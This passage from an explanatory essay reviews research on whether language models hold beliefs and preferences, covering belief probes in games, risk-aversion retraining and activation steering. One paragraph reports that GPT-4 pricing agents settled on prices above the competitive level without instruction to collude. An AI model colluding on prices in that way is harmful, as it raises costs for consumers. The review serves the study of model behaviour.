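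A probe can be accurate because it computes the answer itself. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the information in the prompt. It did nearly as well at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting, but hardly better than chance at identifying the type of opponent or the Nash equilibrium. The models had therefore computed something that the prompt didn't state in any simple form.

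The models would have earned a higher payoff in about 95% of games by choosing the best action given their decoded beliefs. Putting those beliefs into the prompt affected their actions more strongly but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The models also preferred certain action letters, as Buchanan and Foster's models did with identical portfolios.

This is good evidence against treating these three models as expected-utility maximisers with the beliefs that the probe found, but it doesn't show that they ignored their own beliefs. The researchers trained the probe to predict the truth as well as possible, so it may have combined information that the model never combines. In Smolin and Wilder's werewolf games, the stronger models' decisions were consistent with their answers, but Smolin and Wilder didn't measure whether the decisions were good.

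Pricing experiments raise the question of which equilibrium, if any, models will reach. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in their instructions affected how far above that level the prices were.

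The wording didn't change what any price would earn. Game theory can still accommodate its effect, because firms that compete repeatedly have many possible equilibria, and a phrase might steer them towards one, as Schelling thought the name of a strategy could. But to predict the prices, a regulator would have needed to see the prompts as well as know the firms' costs and customers. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may react to different phrases or to none.

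### Changing the model instead of the prompt

The juice experiments on monkeys gave better evidence about causes than these prompts do, because the researchers changed something inside the animal. Few experiments on language models have changed something inside the model to study its preferences.

Buchanan and Foster come closest. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B so that the gap between its scores for two portfolios would match a utility function with a chosen level of risk aversion, β. The original model had a β of about 0.009. They aimed for 0.0045 in one copy and 0.0001, which is almost neutral towards risk, in another. On portfolios that hadn't appeared in training, they estimated β at 0.00456 and 0.000087. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both estimates miss by more than three of their reported standard errors. The misses are tiny for practical purposes.

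Training can give a small model a chosen attitude to risk, at least for portfolios described in this format. This is not very surprising, because the researchers trained the model on the same formula that they later estimated. Asking the model about a different kind of choice, such as whether a farmer should insure his crop, would better test whether it had acquired a preference. The retrained copies also became much less biased towards one letter, but the training had penalised that bias directly. An earlier copy, trained with fewer such penalties, reached the same near-neutral attitude to risk but scored only 0.36 on the test with a worse third option.

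Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. They report that the new preferences carried over to outcomes the model hadn't seen in training and reduced its political bias. These results are a reasonable measure of success for their goal of changing the model's preferences, but they don't establish that the utilities fitted to the original model had produced its choices.

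Other researchers have altered a model's internal activity while it runs, a method called steering. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used it to make models more or less willing to take risks. Sobotka and colleagues steered their models towards particular beliefs about the game, but this only weakly affected the models' final actions. The models may not use their beliefs much when they choose, or the probe may have found a pattern that correlates with the beliefs but isn't the one the models use.

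A better test would have researchers predict how the effect should vary, as they could in the juice experiments. Buchanan and Foster's estimates would allow a similar prediction. Suppose Gemma 2 (9B), an open-weight model with a β of about 0.008, picks a portfolio half the time. Researchers then find the activity that represents the portfolio's risk and alter it as though the standard deviation had risen from 30% to 35%. If the fitted utility describes how the model chooses, the model should now pick the portfolio only about 34% of the time. The same five-point increase should have about twice the effect on a portfolio with twice the risk.
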